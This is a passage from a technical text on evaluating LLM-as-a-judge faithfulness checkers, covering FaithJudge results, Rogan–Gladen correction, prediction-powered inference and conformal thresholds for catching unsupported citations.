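Labels can also go directly into the judge's prompt, as in FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues developed partly because of weaknesses in Vectara's trained checker, HHEM. Since 2023, Vectara has had language models summarise a fixed set of articles and has published a leaderboard showing the share of summaries that HHEM classifies as unfaithful. By 2025 the leaderboard covered more than 130 models.

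FaithJudge relies on FaithBench, which contains 75 articles from that leaderboard, each summarized by ten language models. People marked the faulty passages in the summaries and sorted them into three types. *Unwanted* passages contradict the article or have no support, *benign* ones are absent from the article but supported by general knowledge, and *questionable* ones are unclear. To assess a summary, the judge reads the article together with the other nine summaries and their human annotations. If several of those summaries made the same mistake, the judge can see where people marked it.

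With OpenAI's o3-mini-high as the judge, FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted faults (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 clean ones (13%). Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, was 84.0%. The best method without labelled examples used the same model and reached 68.8%. FaithBench selected articles whose summaries had divided automatic detectors, so both balanced accuracies would probably be higher on ordinary text.

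These figures leave out the unclear and benign cases. A detail that is absent from the source fails the "according to" test even if it is true, but FaithJudge flagged only 34 of the 84 summaries labelled benign. Tamber and colleagues also tested FaithJudge counting every type of fault, and tested it on answers from RAGTruth. The table compares FaithJudge with a FACTS Grounding prompt, using o3-mini-high for both.

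| Data | FACTS Grounding prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| FaithBench, all types of fault | 65.2% | 77.6% |
| RAGTruth, business descriptions | 75.1% | 85.1% |
| RAGTruth, question answering | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% |

FaithJudge's ranking of ten models was also closer to the human ranking than that of Vectara's HHEM leaderboard. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge ordered 6 differently from people, while the leaderboard ordered 16 differently. FaithJudge had an advantage in this comparison because it judged the same summaries that people had labelled, whereas the leaderboard covers many other articles.

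Labelled examples don't make different judges report the same level. Tamber and colleagues had three models use FaithJudge on the same 511 answers from each system, with these unsupported rates:

| System that wrote the answers | o3-mini-high as judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | Llama 4 Maverick as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| o3-mini-high | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
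| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

The rate for o3-mini-high's answers varies threefold across judges. All the judges rank Llama last, but they disagree about the top two. Gemini ranks o3-mini-high's answers above its own by two answers out of 511, so the disagreement doesn't look like self-preference.

A majority vote of these three judges beat the best single judge on three of the four datasets, by up to 3 points of balanced accuracy, and did 1.6 points worse on the fourth. But weaker judges can outvote a good one: on FaithBench's clear cases, adding three weaker judges to o3-mini-high lowered balanced accuracy from 84.0% to 80.2%.

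Tamber and colleagues note that FaithJudge tends to report too few faults, but this depends on how common faults are. A judge that catches 81% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 13% of sound ones reports too low a fault rate when more than about 42% of summaries are faulty, and too high a rate when fewer are. If 10% were faulty, it would report about 20%.

The main limit is that someone must first annotate other answers based on the same source. This is feasible for a benchmark, where new models answer questions about old documents, but not for a live search engine, which retrieves documents that nobody has annotated.

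### Correcting the rate

If a developer knows a judge's catch rate and false-flag rate, arithmetic can remove the bias from the rate it reports. Solving the measured-rate formula for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

Take the strict judge, with *c* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.20, and suppose it flags 23.75% of claims. Then

*p* = (0.2375 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 5%.

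Now suppose that the false-flag rate is really 0.23. The same calculation gives 0.0075 / 0.72, or about 1%, so an error of three percentage points in *f* has changed the estimate fivefold. With *f* = 0.24, the estimate would be negative.

The formula requires a judge that flags unsupported claims more often than supported ones, an assumption that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. As *c* and *f* get closer, the denominator shrinks, which magnifies any error in the numerator.

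*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this correction. The researchers had a model decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar, and they had correct labels for 164 pairs. The model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of the other 94, or 3.2%. The researchers therefore set the corrected rate to zero whenever the model accepted fewer than 3.2% of pairs. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. To include this uncertainty, they recalculated the result 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values of *c* and *f*, and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

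*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a formula for the uncertainty instead. If the judge checks *n* claims, and people have labelled *m*₀ supported and *m*₁ unsupported claims to measure its error rates, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₁] / (*c* − *f*)².

Suppose the strict judge checks 2,000 claims and people label another 200, of which 190 are supported and 10 unsupported. The 95% interval around the 5% estimate is then about 7.7 points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 13%. Knowing *c* and *f* exactly would shrink the margin to 2.5 points either way.

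Nearly all of the extra uncertainty comes from the false-flag rate, because *p*² is tiny when few claims are unsupported. Labels on supported claims therefore do the most to narrow the interval. If the 200 labels were split evenly between supported and unsupported claims, as in AttributionBench, the interval would widen to about 10 points either way.

The people who labelled those 200 claims found 10 of them unsupported, which gives an estimate of 5% without any judge, with an interval of about 3 points either way. In this example, using the human labels alone gives a much more precise estimate than using them to correct the judge.

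*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when correcting a judge's scores with human labels does better than using the same number of human labels alone. If the judge can check unlimited claims and is equally accurate on supported and unsupported ones, it needs to be right at least 85% of the time when half of the claims are unsupported. By the same formula, it needs to be right about 96% of the time when 5% are unsupported. None of seven judges tested on human preferences between chatbots met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier preference benchmark.

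The correction used GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts and human labels for a tenth of the comparisons, and it brought the average error in six chatbots' win rates close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they extended 9 to 13 points either way, too far to distinguish chatbots with similar win rates.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the labelled sample more directly. Instead of estimating *c* and *f*, it measures how far the judge's overall rate is from the human rate on the labelled claims and subtracts the difference:

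*p* = judge's rate on the unlabelled claims − (judge's rate − human rate on the labelled claims).

Suppose people find 10 unsupported claims among the 200 and the judge flags 47. The judge's rate is 18.5 percentage points too high on these claims. If it flags 23.75% of the other 2,000, the corrected estimate of the unsupported rate is 23.75 − 18.5 = 5.25%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

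*p* = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled claims − judge's rate on the labelled claims).

PPI++ with λ = 1 is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels, and a developer can estimate it from the labelled sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues) proves that PPI has smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples if the labelled claims are a random subset. For yes-or-no labels, no method can be more precise than PPI++ with the best λ under the same conditions.

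The table applies the variance formulas to the example, with a true rate of 5%, 200 labelled claims and 2,000 unlabelled ones. It also includes a hypothetical accurate judge with a catch rate of 95% and a false-flag rate of 1%. Each figure is how far the 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate, in percentage points.

| Method | Strict judge (95%, 20%) | Lenient judge (60%, 2%) | Accurate judge (95%, 1%) |
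|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 7.7 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| PPI | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| PPI++ | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

These figures are rough because the labelled sample has only 10 unsupported claims, but they still show how much a judge's quality matters. With PPI++, the accurate judge makes 200 labels as informative as about 690 labels without a judge. The strict judge adds almost nothing with PPI++ and makes the estimate worse without it.

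### Labels from another system or another month

PPI requires the labelled claims to be a random sample of the claims the developer wants to measure, but developers would often prefer to label one set and reuse it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends the Rogan–Gladen estimator for reused labels, because it doesn't assume that the true rate stays the same.

Suppose that the labels come from a system with a true rate of 5%, and the developer uses them to measure a new system whose true rate is 15%. The strict judge keeps the same catch rate and false-flag rate, so it flags 31.25% of the new system's claims. Ignoring sampling error, the methods give:

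| Method | Estimate when the true rate is 15% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 15% |
| PPI | 12.5% |
| PPI++ with the λ that was best for the old system | 6.3% |

PPI++ was the most precise method with fresh labels but the least accurate with old ones, because it relies mainly on the human rate from the old system.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator has its own assumption, that *c* and *f* stay the same, and real judges often violate it. GPT-4o, for example, flagged 6.7% of the research assistants' citations. Correcting that figure with its error rates on SciFact gives

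(0.067 − 0.54) / (0.92 − 0.54) = −124%.

The FACTS figures can fail in the opposite direction. If the average operating point of the two version 2 judges applied to every system, the corrected rate for OpenAI's o4-mini would be about 135%. Its score also counts answers that didn't address the request as failures, but that probably doesn't explain all of the excess over 100%. The judges probably caught a larger share of its faults than they did in testing.

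A developer can at least see that an impossible result is wrong. A smaller change in *f*, such as the three points in the earlier example, would produce a wrong but believable result.

A change in the judge over time is easier to handle. If the provider updates the model, the human labels are still valid because they describe the claims, not the judge. The developer only has to rerun the judge on the labelled claims at the same time as on the new ones.

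### Guaranteeing a catch rate

The corrections above estimate how many claims are unsupported but don't identify which ones. Sending doubtful citations to a human reviewer requires a threshold that lets few unsupported ones through. Goo and colleagues use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for setting thresholds with a guaranteed error rate.

It needs a checker that gives each citation a score, with higher scores meaning stronger support, and a set of *n* citations that people have labelled unsupported. The developer chooses a tolerance α, the share of unsupported citations that may slip through, and sorts the *n* scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the *k*-th score, where

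*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. The rule flags every citation that scores at or below the threshold.

With *n* = 25 and α = 0.10, (*n* + 1)(1 − α) is 23.4, which rounds up to *k* = 24, so the threshold is the second-highest of the 25 scores.

To prove the guarantee, take a new unsupported citation from the same source as the 25. Nothing distinguishes it from them in advance, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the combined order. The rule catches the citation if its score is among the lowest 24, which has a probability of 24/26, or 92.3%. In general the probability is at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α because *k* is rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the checker is poor, but a poor checker has to flag many supported citations to achieve it.

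The adjustment from *n* to *n* + 1 matters when labels are scarce. In 1,000 random splits with 25 labelled citations, Goo and colleagues measured an average catch rate of 92.2% for this rule. Using the 90th percentile of the 25 scores instead caught 84.8%, below the 90% target. With 200 labelled citations, the two methods gave nearly identical results. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine unsupported citations, because with fewer, *k* would exceed *n*.

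The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one. With 25 labelled citations, the threshold's real catch rate would be below 90% for about 27% of calibration sets and below 82% for about 5%.

More seriously, the labelled citation errors may be easier to catch than the ones that matter. Goo and colleagues calibrated AttrScore's thresholds on 1,375 of the mismatched passages described earlier, then applied them to SciFact's contradicted claims.

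| Target catch rate | Threshold | Caught, mismatched passages | Caught, SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.42 | 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 0.47 | 94% | 44% |
| 98% | 0.63 | 98% | 61% |

The SciFact column covers only 71 claims, so the 37% has an interval of 26% to 48%, still far below the target. The checker gave the mismatched passages an average score of 0.20 and the SciFact evidence 0.50, so many SciFact claims scored above a threshold chosen for easier cases. Goo and colleagues consider the SciFact claims close to the hardest a checker would meet and expect real citations to fall between the two sets in difficulty.

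Recalibrating on the SciFact claims raised the threshold to 0.83 and restored the 90% catch rate. A reviewer would then have to read the roughly 46% of the research assistants' citations that the rule flagged, compared with 2.5% to 6.1% at the original threshold.

A guaranteed catch rate also limits how high the true unsupported-claim rate can be. The flagged citations include at least the unsupported ones that the rule catches, so *q* ≥ *pc*, and therefore

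*p* ≤ *q* / *c*.

The original threshold flagged 6.1% of the citations in PaperQA2's answers. If it catches 90% of the unsupported ones, no more than about 6.8% of those citations are unsupported, whatever the false-flag rate. If it catches only 37%, the limit is about 16.5%. The stricter threshold has a more believable catch rate, but its limit is about 51%, which is too high to tell us much.

Goo and colleagues advise developers to label at least 200 flagged citations from their own system and recalibrate on those. Using their own system's output is sound, but labelling only flagged citations would undermine the guarantee. The unsupported citations that the checker missed have high scores and would be left out of the sample, so the new threshold would be too low. A random sample avoids this but takes far more labelling. If 5% of a system's citations are unsupported, finding 25 of them takes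 about 500 labels.
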